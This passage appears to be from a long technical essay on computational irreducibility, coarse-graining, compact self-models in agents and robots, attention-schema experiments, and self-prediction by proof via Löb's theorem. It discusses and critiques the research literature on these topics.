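Wolfram's main examples were elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells with value 1 or 0. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, so a rule specifies eight new values, one for each combination. There are therefore 2^8 = 256 possible rules, numbered from 0 to 255.

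If an automaton starts with a single black cell, row n of its pattern is up to 2n + 1 cells wide, so working out the rows one by one takes on the order of n² cell updates, or about a million for row 1,000. Some rules have a much faster method. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, describe the rows of rule 158 directly: if n is even, row n is the block 1110 written n/2 times, followed by a 1. Writing row 1,000 from this description takes about 2,000 steps. They saw no comparable description for rule 30, whose rows look random.

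Wolfram's idea is hard to state exactly. If we require that every method pass through exactly the same states as the process, we ask too much. A program might go through slightly altered versions of the states and correct only the last one, and nobody would call that a shortcut. Nor can we ask about one particular state, since prediction is trivial for a single case. Zwirn and Delahaye therefore define irreducibility for a function f on the whole numbers, such as the function that gives row n of an automaton:

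- An enumerating machine computes f(n) by producing f(1), f(2) and so on in order. Let T(n) be the number of steps that the most efficient one takes.
- A machine M approximates an enumerating machine if, on its way to f(n), it produces data r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, and one fixed program P can turn each rᵢ into f(i) in far fewer steps than T(i)/i, the average cost of one stage.
- The function f is computationally irreducible if every machine that computes f approximates an enumerating machine.

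They then prove that no machine computes an irreducible function substantially faster than enumeration does. Take any machine M that computes f, and at each stage let P turn rᵢ into f(i) and write it down. The combined machine enumerates f, so it needs about T(n) steps or more. But P contributes only a small part of these, since each of its n runs is much shorter than an average stage. So M by itself must already take about T(n) steps. (The definition ignores constant factors, because any machine can gain one by packing several steps into a single larger step.)

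Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, revised the definition and distinguished two grades of irreducibility. If a function is strongly irreducible, every method of computing its value at n has to go through the earlier values, or close relatives of them, for every n. If it is merely irreducible, this only has to be true for infinitely many n. Zwirn's example is a function that returns 1 for every even number and the value of a strongly irreducible function for every odd number. An agent built like this would count as irreducible but would still know half of its outputs immediately.

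Neither paper proves that any function satisfies these definitions. In 2011 Zwirn and Delahaye left this as an open problem and listed some candidates, including rule 30, rule 110, the nth prime number, and 2^n written in base 10. At least two of these don't belong on the list because they have shortcuts. Zwirn noted two years later that a machine computing 3^n can skip many of the earlier powers, because 3^(2n) is 3^n × 3^n. The same method works for 2^n. Mathematicians can also count the primes below a large number without listing them all, which gives a shortcut to the nth prime. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) restates the definition and still refers to possible candidates.

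The agent with the large N isn't irreducible in this sense either. The definition covers every machine that computes f, including one that has the primes written into it and so skips almost all the squarings. An agent may therefore have to run every step even though its program is reducible, and failing to find a shortcut is weak evidence that there is none.

One can also search for shortcuts by experiment. In *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011) tried to compute the output of every Turing machine with two symbols and three or four internal states faster than the machine itself does. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. They used a program that looks for formulas that generate given sequences of whole numbers. An agent could do the same with its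 own past outputs, but a formula that fits a thousand outputs may fail on the next one, so the agent would have to prove the formula correct or accept some risk of error.

### Whether every prediction contains a copy

Wolfram suggested that irreducibility explains why human choices seem free. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord replied that a will can seem free without being free. In response to this objection, Krumm and Müller's *Free Agency and Determinism* (2023) looks for a more informative property of the agent itself, which it calls computational sourcehood. A process has this property if reproducing its outputs typically requires running a near-exact image of the process, however slowly.

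In one thought experiment, John Smith is a talented and emotional cook who can make thousands of different breakfasts. Some mornings he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. On others he remembers his travels in Vietnam and makes pho. One evening, scientists scan his apartment, including his brain and body, and start a perfect simulation on a computer locked in a safe. The next day he makes the Canadian omelette, and the computer gives the same answer. The scientists tell him that his thoughts of his wife made no difference, since his state the night before had already determined what he would make.

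In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, the simulation may finish before or after breakfast. Krumm and Müller argue that the timing can't affect whether John was free, which depends on whether the computer had to go through something that corresponds to his thoughts about his wife. If the computer did, the process in the safe contained another copy of John, and we can still say that John was the source of the choice. If it arrived at the omelette by some unrelated route, he has reason to worry that he wasn't.

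Krumm and Müller make this precise using universal Turing machines. A universal machine takes the text of any program T and an input x, and returns T(x). They conjecture that for a large class of programs T, every universal machine, on most inputs, passes through images of all of T's successive states. The conjecture is stronger than irreducibility because it also covers predictors that take a thousand times as long as the original program.

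But what counts as an image? Krumm and Müller define it with a set S of permitted read-out functions. A machine T′ simulates T if some function φ in S recovers T's history from that of T′. One applies φ to each successive state of T′ and discards the cases where φ returns "not a valid state". What is left must be exactly the sequence of T's states, for every input. They write this as

$$T \preceq_S T'$$

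and call the relation a simulation preorder. Every machine simulates itself, and if one machine simulates a second that simulates a third, it simulates the third as well. A standard textbook universal machine passes this test easily. It keeps T's current state and tape in marked regions of its own tape, so φ only has to find the markers and read off what follows them.

The conjecture fails if it is meant to cover every program. Krumm and Müller describe a machine that, on an input of length n, computes the 2^n-th prime and then outputs nothing. For a 100-bit input, that is roughly the 10^30th prime. Adding useless internal states to this machine gives infinitely many variants that behave identically. Suppose a textbook universal machine is modified to check first whether its program is one of these variants and, if so, to halt immediately with no output. It is still a universal machine because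 it always returns the right output, but it skips computing the prime for all of these variants.

This patch works for any program whose shortcut somebody could write down. A universal machine with the factors 7 and 11 built in can recognise the agent at the fork and return "left" without doing the million squarings, so that agent is not the source of its choice in Krumm and Müller's sense. The agent with the large N is not the source of its choice either, because a machine with the prime factors of N built in exists whether or not anyone knows them. Krumm and Müller therefore restrict the conjecture to programs that are neither trivial nor extremely inefficient, but they do not define this class.

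The read-out functions cause more trouble. If φ may only copy, a machine can simulate only machines whose states are identical to its own at every step, so even the textbook universal machine fails. If φ may be any computable function that always gives an answer, the definition is too easy to satisfy. Consider a clock machine that ignores its input and only counts steps. When the clock reaches 500, φ can run T for 500 steps and return the result. By the definition, the clock then simulates T and every other program, even though φ does all the computation.

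Limiting φ's running time doesn't solve this. The clock can write one mark on its tape per step, so a φ that runs T for one step per mark takes time proportional to the length of what it reads, which is about as fast as a read-out function can be. A time limit also excludes genuine simulations. Krumm and Müller sketch a universal machine that runs T step by step but encrypts every part of T's working tape that it isn't using, with a key that takes exponentially long to compute. This machine really does go through T's states, but no quick function can read them off. (They give this argument informally, with three assumptions they do not prove.)

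Their last proposal replaces the condition on speed with one on structure. If two states of T are close together, the states of U that represent them should be too. This excludes the clock, because changing a single bit of T's state may require a completely different time on the clock. However, they have no general definition of "close" and suspect that counting the differing bits will not work. They leave both the conjecture and its exact wording open.

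If some version of the conjecture is true of an agent, then on most inputs the agent cannot exactly predict its complete output within the same run. The prediction would have to go through all of the agent's states before the agent finished doing so, which the step count for program S rules out. But the conjecture is about reproducing outputs exactly, and a less exact prediction, such as that John will cook something with eggs, may require far less than a copy of John.

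### Answers that leave out the detail

Coarse-graining, which means grouping the states of a system and ignoring the detail within each group, sometimes makes an apparently irreducible process easy to predict. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tried it on all 256 elementary automata. They divided the row of cells into blocks of N cells and looked for a function P that turns each block into a single new cell, together with a new rule B for the new cells. The original rule A and the new rule B have to satisfy

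$$P\big(A^{N t}(a)\big) = B^{t}\big(P(a)\big)$$

for every starting row a and every number of steps t. In words, running the original for Nt steps and then grouping the cells gives the same result as grouping them first and running the new rule for t steps. Mathematicians say that the two operations commute. When they do, someone who only cares about the blocks can ignore the original automaton after the first row.

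One of their examples is rule 146, which produces a random-looking pattern. They group the cells into blocks of three and let P turn a block black only if all three cells are black. The new rule is then rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. Under rule 146, a cell becomes black only when it and both neighbours are black, or when it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Trying the combinations shows that three black cells in a row can only come from five in a row one step earlier, which can only come from seven, and those from nine. So a block is black after three steps only if it and the blocks on either side were completely black at the start.

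This gives an exact long-range forecast with almost no computation. After a million steps, the row contains three adjacent black cells only if the starting row contained at least 2,000,003 adjacent black cells. But nearly all of rule 146's random-looking pattern consists of single or paired black cells, which the coarse description shows as white. An agent whose action depended on the colour of one particular cell would learn very little from the coarse description.

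Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the versions of them that swap left and right, black and white, or both. Israeli and Goldenfeld didn't know whether these rules have no coarse-graining or whether their computers were too slow to find one.

The 240 include rule 110, which is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude from this that rule 110 is irreducible in Wolfram's looser sense. Zwirn and Delahaye consider it only a candidate for irreducibility. They use the time-hierarchy theorem to prove that a universal Turing machine can't be sped up much across all programs, but particular programs could still have large shortcuts.

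The coarse-graining of rule 110 to a predictable rule is also trivial, as Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge. The pattern 01010 can appear in the starting row, but rule 110 never produces it. If P turns a block of five cells black only when the block is 01010, every block is white from the first coarse step onwards. The forecast "there will be no 01010" is always correct but gives almost no other information. The figure of 240 therefore shows how often some coarse description exists, but it is little evidence of how often a useful one does.

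The same caution applies to Israeli and Goldenfeld's later argument, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, that the chance of finding a coarse-graining approaches certainty as the blocks grow. Finding one can also take a lot of computation. With blocks of four cells there are 2^16 = 65,536 ways to define P, and with blocks of seven there are about 3.4 × 10^38. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) presents a search that drops a whole family of candidates as soon as one contradiction appears, which made it possible to cover blocks of up to seven cells on a laptop. Song and Grochow found 56 new coarse-grainings between elementary rules, all with blocks of five or six cells, but they had no way to prove that a rule has no others.

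Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two kinds of detail that coarse-graining can discard. The first kind has no effect on what the system does later, even at the finest level, and discarding it leaves a rule as complex as the old one. The second kind does affect the system's future, and a complex process becomes simple only if we discard detail of this kind. This works when the discarded detail affects only other detail that we also discard.

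The agent at the fork shows how this can fail to predict a choice. Suppose it keeps track only of its number's remainder on division by 7. Because 7 divides 77, it can square these smaller remainders directly and always agree with the full calculation. The remainders alternate between 2 and 4, and after a million squarings the result is 2, so the final number is one of 2, 9, 16, 23 and so on up to 72. Six of these eleven numbers are even and five are odd, so the agent still can't tell which way it will go.

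The agent needs the parity, but grouping the numbers into odd and even doesn't work as a coarse-graining. Both 4 and 16 are even, but squaring 4 gives 16, which is even, and squaring 16 leaves a remainder of 25 after division by 77, which is odd. The parity of the current number therefore doesn't always determine the parity of the next. An agent can predict its act by coarse-graining only if some grouping both commutes with its program and keeps the distinction on which the act depends. Lloyd's wife had such a grouping for his lunch orders, because almost nothing else that went on in his head affected them.

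### An attempt to ground agency in irreducibility

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, argues that truly autonomous agents must be unpredictable from outside. Azadi calls an agent autonomous if it has internal states that don't depend only on its current input, if those states help generate its actions, and if it can read from and write to its surroundings. According to Azadi, an autonomous agent that pursues arbitrary goals can carry out any computation, so some questions about its future are undecidable, meaning that no program answers them correctly in every case. Azadi concludes from this that the agent's behaviour is computationally irreducible for some starting states.

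The definition of autonomy is too weak to support the first step. A thermostat that remembers its last three readings meets all three conditions but can't carry out arbitrary computations. To prove the step, Azadi chooses the agent's internal rule so that it copies a universal Turing machine, with the environment as its tape. This shows that an autonomous agent can be universal, but not that every autonomous agent is. The argument seems to rely mostly on the added condition about arbitrary goals, and few agents, including people, can achieve arbitrary goals.

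The second step is correct for universal agents, but it concerns whether the agent will *ever* reach a certain state, for every possible starting point. Like the halting argument, it doesn't apply to what the agent will do by a known deadline.

The third step fails. Azadi supposes that a shortcut exists and uses it to check the agent's state at time 1, 2, 3 and so on, stopping if the state in question appears. If the state never appears, the search runs forever. Ordinary simulation can already do this much, so supposing a shortcut leads to no contradiction. A simple counterexample is a universal machine modified to count idly to 2^k after its kth real step. Whether it ever halts is still undecidable, yet anyone can compute its state at a late time exponentially faster by skipping the counting.

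Azadi's formal definition of irreducibility excludes the processes it is meant to capture, those whose running time keeps growing as their inputs get longer. It requires that, for almost all inputs, the shortest program that produces the output from the input be about as long as the number of steps the process takes. But the process's own program does this, and its length is fixed, so a thousand-bit program that runs for a billion steps fails the test. Zwirn and Delahaye had already rejected a different definition based on description length in 2011, partly because it makes no sense for functions whose only outputs are yes and no.

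Azadi also states, within a definition, that artificial intelligence systems "cannot possess genuine agency or autonomy", citing the biologist Johannes Jaeger. The theorems don't support this exclusion, because the conditions for autonomy are purely computational and the agent in the main proof copies a Turing machine.

Proving that an agent contains an irreducible process would not show that its actions are unpredictable. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe an automaton in which each cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow rule 128, and neither affects the other. An agent that computed like this and acted only on the digits could carry out any computation in its letters, and an observer or the agent itself could still predict its actions any number of steps ahead.

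## Compact self-models: what they keep and what they leave out

Running an agent's full program shows everything the agent will do, but usually too late to count as a forecast. A compact self-model is much smaller than the agent it describes, or takes much less computation to use. It predicts less about the agent's behavior, and some of its predictions are wrong. Whether it is good enough depends on what the agent is trying to predict.

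In *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky defined an object A* as a model of an object A for an observer B to the extent that B can use A* to answer the questions B cares about. An underground map is an excellent model of the railway for a passenger changing trains but a poor one for an engineer digging a tunnel. In a self-model, the agent is both the observer B and the object A.

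Minsky saw no paradox in a machine containing a model of itself. The self-model can be much simpler than the machine, and the model of the machine inside it can be empty, so the models don't nest forever. He thought even a complete self-model was possible, since a machine can contain its own program text.

### A delivery agent with a one-line rule

Suppose a delivery agent starts each morning with eight parcels for eight addresses. Its planner goes through every possible order of the addresses, discards those that would miss a deadline, and picks the shortest of the rest. There are 8! = 40,320 orders, and totaling the eight legs of a route takes seven additions. Including the comparisons between routes, the planner may need about 322,000 steps before the agent can set off.

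The agent has also noticed that it goes to the nearest address first. Finding the nearest of eight addresses takes seven comparisons, so this rule predicts the first stop in about 1/46,000 of the steps the planner needs. With twelve addresses, the planner would need about 5.7 billion steps and the rule would need eleven.

Suppose the rule correctly predicts the agent's first stop on 900 of 1,000 mornings. On 90 others, the agent starts with an address slightly further away because this makes the whole route shorter. On the remaining 10, it first drives across town to deliver urgent medicine.

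The overall error rate is 10%, but the rate that matters depends on the question. The depot staff only want to know whether to open the north or south gate. If 80 of the 90 near misses are on the same side of the depot as the nearest address, and none of the medicine trips are, the rule gets the gate wrong on 20 mornings, or 2%. Patients want to know whether their medicine will come first. If the agent carried urgent medicine on 12 mornings and took it to the patient first each time, the rule was wrong on 10 of them, or 83%.

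Adding the exception "unless a parcel contains urgent medicine" requires eight more checks and removes all 10 of these errors. The overall error rate falls only from 10% to 9%, so anyone looking only at that rate would miss most of the improvement.

### Four things a self-model can keep

The rule summarises the agent's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do in different circumstances. The agent could also keep a record of its past behaviour, a model of its goals, or a simplified model of its own mechanism.

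| What the self-model keeps | The delivery agent's version | Where it works | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past behaviour | A log of each morning's addresses and first stop | Mornings like earlier ones | New combinations of addresses |
| Dispositions | "I go to the nearest address first" | Ordinary mornings, in very few steps | Mornings when something else decides the choice |
| Goals | "I want the shortest route that meets every deadline" | New situations where the best act is obvious | Cases where finding the best act is hard, or the planner makes mistakes |
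| Mechanism | "I compare every order, so each extra parcel makes me much slower" | Predicting how long planning will take | Predicting which address comes first |

Of these models, the goal model works best in new situations. If a flood closes a bridge, the agent can infer that it will avoid the bridge, even if the log contains no floods. But to predict its first stop from "the shortest route that meets every deadline", the agent must normally find that route, which is the planner's whole job. The goal model saves steps only when the goal makes the next action obvious, for example when one parcel is due in ten minutes. It also predicts what would best serve the agent's goals, which is not what the agent will do if its planner runs out of time. A model of the mechanism helps in that case, so a capable agent would probably combine several kinds of self-model. Minsky expected any highly intelligent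 creature to have a special model of its own problem-solving, because planning involves deciding where to direct its own effort.

### Hibbard's self-modelling agent

Sometimes an agent has to predict how well it will act after it has changed. Suppose the delivery agent can buy a faster processor. The processor's value depends on the routes the agent would find with it, but the agent doesn't yet have the computing power to find them. Hibbard points out in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* that the world keeps changing while a slow agent simulates a faster version of itself.

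The standard theoretical agent judges an action by looking ahead through every possible sequence of later observations and actions. Hibbard's agent learns from its past instead. It scores each moment with a utility between 0 and 1, which measures how well things are going. For each past action, taken at time i, it then combines the utilities from then until the present time t into an observed value:

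$$ov_i = \frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, u_j}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}$$

The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later utilities count for less. The denominator corrects for recent actions having had less time to show their effects. If γ is ½ and the utilities since the action were 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, the sum is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.75, and dividing by the denominator, 7/8, gives about 0.86.

The agent adds these values to its history as if it had observed them. It then looks for the program that best explains the extended history, preferring short programs. That program models the agent and its environment together, including how well the agent's choices tend to turn out. The agent uses it to estimate the value of each possible next action and takes the action with the highest estimate.

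Hibbard draws an analogy to chess, where Ferreira found an approximate relation between a program's search depth and its playing strength. Someone who knows this relation can predict how well an improved program will play before anyone builds it, but not which moves it will make.

Hibbard's agent avoids the endless regress of self-simulation by learning values from its past instead of computing its future. Another circularity appears if the agent's utility function refers to its learned model, because the values then depend on the utilities, the utilities on the model, and the model on the values. Hibbard removes it by computing utilities with the model from the previous time step. The string-length program, which calls itself on a shorter string, halts for a similar reason. Avoiding circularity doesn't depend on the self-model being approximate, since an exact model from the previous step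 would also work, and a rough model would be circular if it depended on its own current output.

The proposal has not been tested in experiments. Hibbard says the resources needed to find the best program grow exponentially with the length of the history, so a real agent would have to approximate. The agent's evidence about faster processors is also limited to the upgrades it has already had. If it has never had one, it can only guess from similar events in its history. Its model predicts how well each action would turn out, so it still has to compare the actions to find out which one it will take. Self-predicting universal agents, by contrast, also assign probabilities to their own next actions.

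### Robots that learn their own bodies

In practice, the most useful self-models have been robots' models of their own bodies. In 2006 Bongard, Zykov and Lipson built a four-legged robot that worked out its own structure by moving its motors and reading its sensors. It used the model to find a way to walk. When part of a leg was missing, it revised the model and found another gait.

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) traces this line of work through several later robots. In 2022 Chen and colleagues trained a self-model that a robot can use to answer one kind of question, whether its body occupies a given point in space when its joints are in given positions. This is close to a literal use of Minsky's definition, and it is enough for planning movements that avoid collisions. In 2023 Díaz Ledezma and Haddadin published a machine-learning method that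 lets a robot discover the form of its body.

A body model predicts what will happen if the program issues a command, but not which command the program will issue. For example, it may predict that a robot's arm would hit the shelf if the robot reached left, without predicting whether the robot will reach left.

### A model of one's own attention

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposed that the brain also has a simplified model of its own attention, the process of selecting some information for deeper processing. He called this model the attention schema. *Illusionism Big and Small* compares it to the body schema, the brain's model of the body. Just as the brain needs a model of the arm to help control the arm, it may need a model of attention to help control attention.

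*The attention schema theory* adds that the schema leaves out most of the mechanism of attention and that people base their reports about their awareness on it. This would explain why awareness seems non-physical to them. Minsky had similarly argued that people believe mind and body are separate because, when asked about their nature, they describe a self-model whose physical and psychological parts have no clear connection. If either explanation is right, a self-model can be good for control and still misrepresent how the system works.

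The claim about control is easier to test. *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent* (Wilterson and Graziano, 2021) reports an experiment in which an agent had to use a paddle to catch a ball falling through visual noise. The agent could move a small window, its "attention", that cleared the noise inside it. It needed an attention schema to learn the task, but the researchers had built in the schema as an exact copy of the window's position.

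Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, asked whether an agent would develop an attention schema without being given one. They added a spare grid containing a black square, which the agent could move independently of the window. The agent learned to use the square to keep track of its attention. Its average reward for tracking the ball was 3.74 out of 4. This fell to 0.93 when the square moved at random and to −0.82 when they removed it. An agent trained without the square reached only −0.39.

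The square didn't follow the window exactly, yet an agent with an exact copy did no better, scoring 3.73. Piefke and colleagues trained separate networks to locate the window among 64 positions, and these were right 60% of the time from the visible scene alone and 81% of the time from the scene and the square together. The scene already showed much about the window's position, so the square only had to supply some of the missing information. The square was most useful at intermediate noise levels. When the noise turned every pixel outside the window black, the agent could easily see where its window was without the square.

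So a self-model can leave out what the agent can easily observe in another way. But the experiment may show the value of memory as much as the value of self-knowledge. Piefke and colleagues had removed the memory bank used in the 2021 design, so the square was one of the few ways the agent could carry information from one moment to the next. Such experiments also don't explain awareness. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) argues that showing why a model of attention helps with control doesn't yet show why such a model should lead to reports of awareness.

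### Networks that become simpler when they model themselves

Adding a self-model to an agent changes the agent, so the model may be out of date as soon as it is in place. However, the change may also make the agent easier to model. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, tested this on networks that classified handwritten digits, small photographs or film reviews. Some networks also had to output the activations of their own inner units, which are the numbers those units produce. Training minimised the total penalty

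$$L = w_c L_c + \frac{w_s}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat a_i - a_i)^2$$

Here L_c is the penalty for wrong classifications, the a_i are the n activations, and the â_i are the network's predictions of them. The weights w_c and w_s set the importance of the two tasks. Because training can change the activations as well as the predictions, a network can reduce its penalty by becoming more predictable.

Premakumar and colleagues trained each version ten times and measured complexity in two ways: by the spread of the connection weights in the last layer, and by the real log canonical threshold, which estimates how many parameters a network effectively uses. The self-modelling networks were simpler on both measures in all three tasks. The threshold generally fell further as self-modelling got more weight, while accuracy mostly stayed about the same and rose slightly on film reviews. But digit networks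 with only 64 or 128 hidden units failed to learn their main task properly when the self-modelling weight, w_s, was 20 or 50.

These networks didn't get any answer early, as a forecast would. In the digit networks, the layer that had to output the activations also received them as input, so it could have copied them. A follow-up post by the same team, *self prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, replies that the layer didn't become a pure copier. Pure copying would have made the layer's weight matrix W equal to the identity matrix I, which leaves its input unchanged, but W − I did not shrink to zero.

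The post also discusses whether self-modelling is just weight decay, a standard technique that keeps networks simple by penalising large weights. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, whatever the data. In a single layer with activations A, the self-modelling penalty pulls the weight matrix W towards the identity I, with a gradient of 2(W − I)AAᵀ, so the strength of the pull depends on the activations. The two penalties are therefore different, but only an experiment could show whether they produce networks that differ in ways that matter.

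If self-modelling makes a network more regular, it should be easier for other networks to read. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) trained networks to classify pictures, some with an attention schema that had to predict the network's own attention. They then gave a receiving network records of a sending network's attention, which it had to classify as real or scrambled. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

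| | Receiver with a schema | Receiver without a schema |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender with a schema | 80.87% | 70.61% |
| Sender without a schema | 54.58% | 52.78% |

A schema in the sender raised accuracy by 18 to 26 percentage points, while one in the receiver raised it by 2 to 10. So self-modelling mainly made a network easier for others to read. In a second task, pairs of networks coloured in a picture together and lost reward when they coloured the same pixels. Average reward was 2.04 for pairs with two schemas, 1.91 for pairs with one, and 1.76 for pairs with none. This agrees with preliminary results in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023), which found that a schema can help agents work together.

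However, the networks with schemas also had extra layers that set some attention scores to zero, and their records included those zeros. The zeros may have made scrambling easier to spot, even if learning to predict itself had no effect on the sender. Farrell and colleagues checked that the extra parts gave no general advantage in learning to classify new pictures, but a better control would be a network with the extra layers and no self-prediction.

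Their result casts some doubt on one reason Hibbard (2015) gives for self-modelling in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, which is that it could help an agent avoid being predicted by others. The experiment doesn't refute the proposal, because the two designs are very different, but an agent trained to predict itself could easily become more transparent to others too.

### Old models and new territory

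The delivery agent's one-line rule describes the agent as it was when it collected the log. Suppose engineers change the planner to minimize battery use instead of distance, and the rule's error rate rises from 10% to 40%. The agent can discover this by writing down a forecast each morning and checking it against what it does. If the misses are independent, the chance of six or more in 20 mornings is about 1% at the old error rate and about 87% at the new one. So 20 mornings are usually enough to reveal the change, but until then the agent will be using a bad rule.

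The change to an agent determines which parts of its self-model become wrong. The new instructions immediately make the goal model wrong, but the model of the mechanism remains correct because the agent still compares every order. If the engineers had instead installed a faster planner that found the same routes, the goal model would still be correct, but the estimates of planning time would be wrong.

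An agent can also make its self-model accurate by following it. Suppose the delivery agent stops planning and always goes to the nearest address because that's what it expects itself to do. The original rule now predicts every choice correctly, but the medicine may arrive late on 10 mornings in 1,000. As with an agent built to defy its predictions, the solution is to store the predictions where the planner won't read them.

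A self-model with a good record can still fail in situations the record doesn't cover. Tomaszewski studied this in a network with 24 parts, some of which were backups for others. The system disabled its own parts, singly and in pairs, and recorded how much its performance dropped. It then trained a self-model on these results to predict the effect of disabling pairs it had not yet tried. Across 30 runs, the average prediction error fell from 0.0335 after trying 4 pairs to 0.0148 after trying 56.

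A much simpler method, adding the recorded damage from disabling each part alone, did even better in a test on untried pairs. This works for most pairs but fails badly for backups, where losing either part does little harm and losing both does a lot. The learned self-model got the direction of this interaction right for 58 of 60 backup pairs. But it did poorly with parts that complement each other, and when the system used it to choose how to rearrange itself, the choices were not significantly better than those based on the plain record.

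The usual remedy is to specify the conditions under which a self-model may be used. The delivery agent could use its rule only on mornings with at most eight parcels and no urgent medicine. On other mornings, it would run its planner and go without an early prediction. Checking these conditions takes only a few steps, but it guards only against the kinds of novelty that somebody thought of. A morning with a flooded bridge would still pass the check if it met the parcel and medicine conditions.

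### What an agent can't learn by watching itself

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin argue in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (2024) that physics makes some of these gaps permanent. They consider a finite system that exchanges a limited amount of information with its surroundings. Any useful measuring process inside such a system has more internal structure than it can measure. They conclude that no part of the system can determine by observation how it or another part would respond to every input. Adding another part to monitor the first doesn't help, because the new part has the same limitation.

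They say that for systems without quantum effects, the result follows from Moore's older theorem that no finite series of experiments on a sealed box can establish what function the box computes. For example, after 1,000 mornings, the delivery agent's log is consistent with "nearest first, except for medicine and some near misses", but also with a program that behaves this way until the 1,001st morning and then does something completely different.

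When its model of another part goes stale, a monitoring part can therefore tell from statistics that the other part's behavior has changed, but not what that part is now responding to. After twenty mornings of wrong predictions, the delivery agent may tell that something has changed, but not that its planner is now saving battery power.

Fields and colleagues accept that systems can have and use self-models, but they conclude that a system can't empirically test its own self-model and that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory", meaning largely made up after the fact. This goes too far. An agent that has compared its forecasts with what it did on 1,000 mornings has tested its rule in the ordinary sense, even though no such test can certify the rule for every possible morning. A rule with a known error rate of 9% is also much better than a made-up account.

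The theorem is about learning from observation, but an agent with its own source code can also examine that code. Fields and colleagues reply that, by Rice's theorem, no general method can determine from a program's text what function it computes. But this, like the halting argument, is a claim about all programs. A particular delivery agent may still be able to show from its code that it will never choose a route that delivers urgent medicine late when another route would be on time.

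## Predicting one's own output by proof

An agent that can read its own code can sometimes prove what it will do without running the code. For example, the delivery agent's planner discards late routes first, so the agent can prove that it will never deliver urgent medicine late when some route meets every deadline. The proof needs only that fact, so it is as short for eighty parcels as for eight.

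A computer can carry out such arguments in a formal system, which is a set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. A program can check a proof in such a system line by line. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, can describe the run of any program. If a program halts and returns 7, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove that it does by listing the machine's state after every step.

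But a proof of that kind just writes out the brute-force computation. A commenter on *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* points out that the proof grows faster than the run, because it has to write out the contents of the memory repeatedly. A machine that runs for n steps can fill up to n cells, so the proof may need on the order of n² symbols, or about half a million for a run of a thousand steps. A proof saves work only if it uses some general property of the code, as the one about the medicine does.

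Finding a proof can also take far longer than reading it. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^34 texts of just 20 characters, so trying every text in order is practical only for very short proofs.

### A program that returns 1 because it can prove that it will

The programmer Vladimir Slepnev, writing as Cousin it, asks in *AI cooperation in practice* what the following program returns. The program has its own source code and searches all proofs up to some very large length for one showing that it returns 1. If it finds one, it returns 1. Otherwise it does the same for 2, then for 3, and if all three searches fail, it returns 0.

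This program must halt because there are only finitely many texts to try, unlike program S, which ran itself to find out what it returned and never halted. But it's hard to see what this program returns. Perhaps it finds a proof that it returns 1, and then returns 1, which makes the proof correct. Or perhaps it finds no such proof and moves on, which also looks consistent.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the question. Write □p for "p has a proof in the system S", and S ⊢ p for "S proves p". LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, state it for any formal system S that includes Peano arithmetic:

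$$\text{if } S \vdash \Box p \to p, \text{ then } S \vdash p$$

In words, if a system can prove that p is true provided p has a proof, then it can prove p outright.

A consistent system like Peano arithmetic can't prove "if p is provable, then p is true" for every p, though it seems that a good system should. For example, let p be "7 is even". If Peano arithmetic could prove "if 7 is provably even, then 7 is even", then by Löb's theorem it could also prove that 7 is even, which would make it inconsistent.

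For Slepnev's program, let p be "the program returns 1". □p → p is easy to prove from the code, because if p has a proof within the length limit, the first search finds it and the program returns 1. By Löb's theorem, p has a proof, so the program finds it and returns 1.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then p". Such a sentence exists for much the same reason that a program can contain its own text. The argument then runs as follows, all of it inside the system:

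1. Suppose ψ has a proof. Then "if ψ has a proof, then p" has one too, because it is equivalent to ψ.
2. The system can check the proof of ψ, so it can also prove that ψ has a proof.
3. Combining these two results gives a proof of p.
4. We assumed that p is true if it has a proof, so p is true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 have shown that if ψ has a proof, then p. But this is ψ, so we have now proved ψ.
6. Since ψ has a proof, p follows by step 5.

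The proof that the program finds can't be a replay of the program's run, because the run includes finding and checking that proof, so a replay would have to contain itself along with the rest of the run.

The program correctly predicts its output before returning it, but it would have returned 2 if its code had looked for a proof of 2 first. It makes its prediction true by acting on it, like the fatalist agent that does whatever it hears it will do. Löb's theorem explains why the program has a prediction to act on.

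### Proofs of limited length

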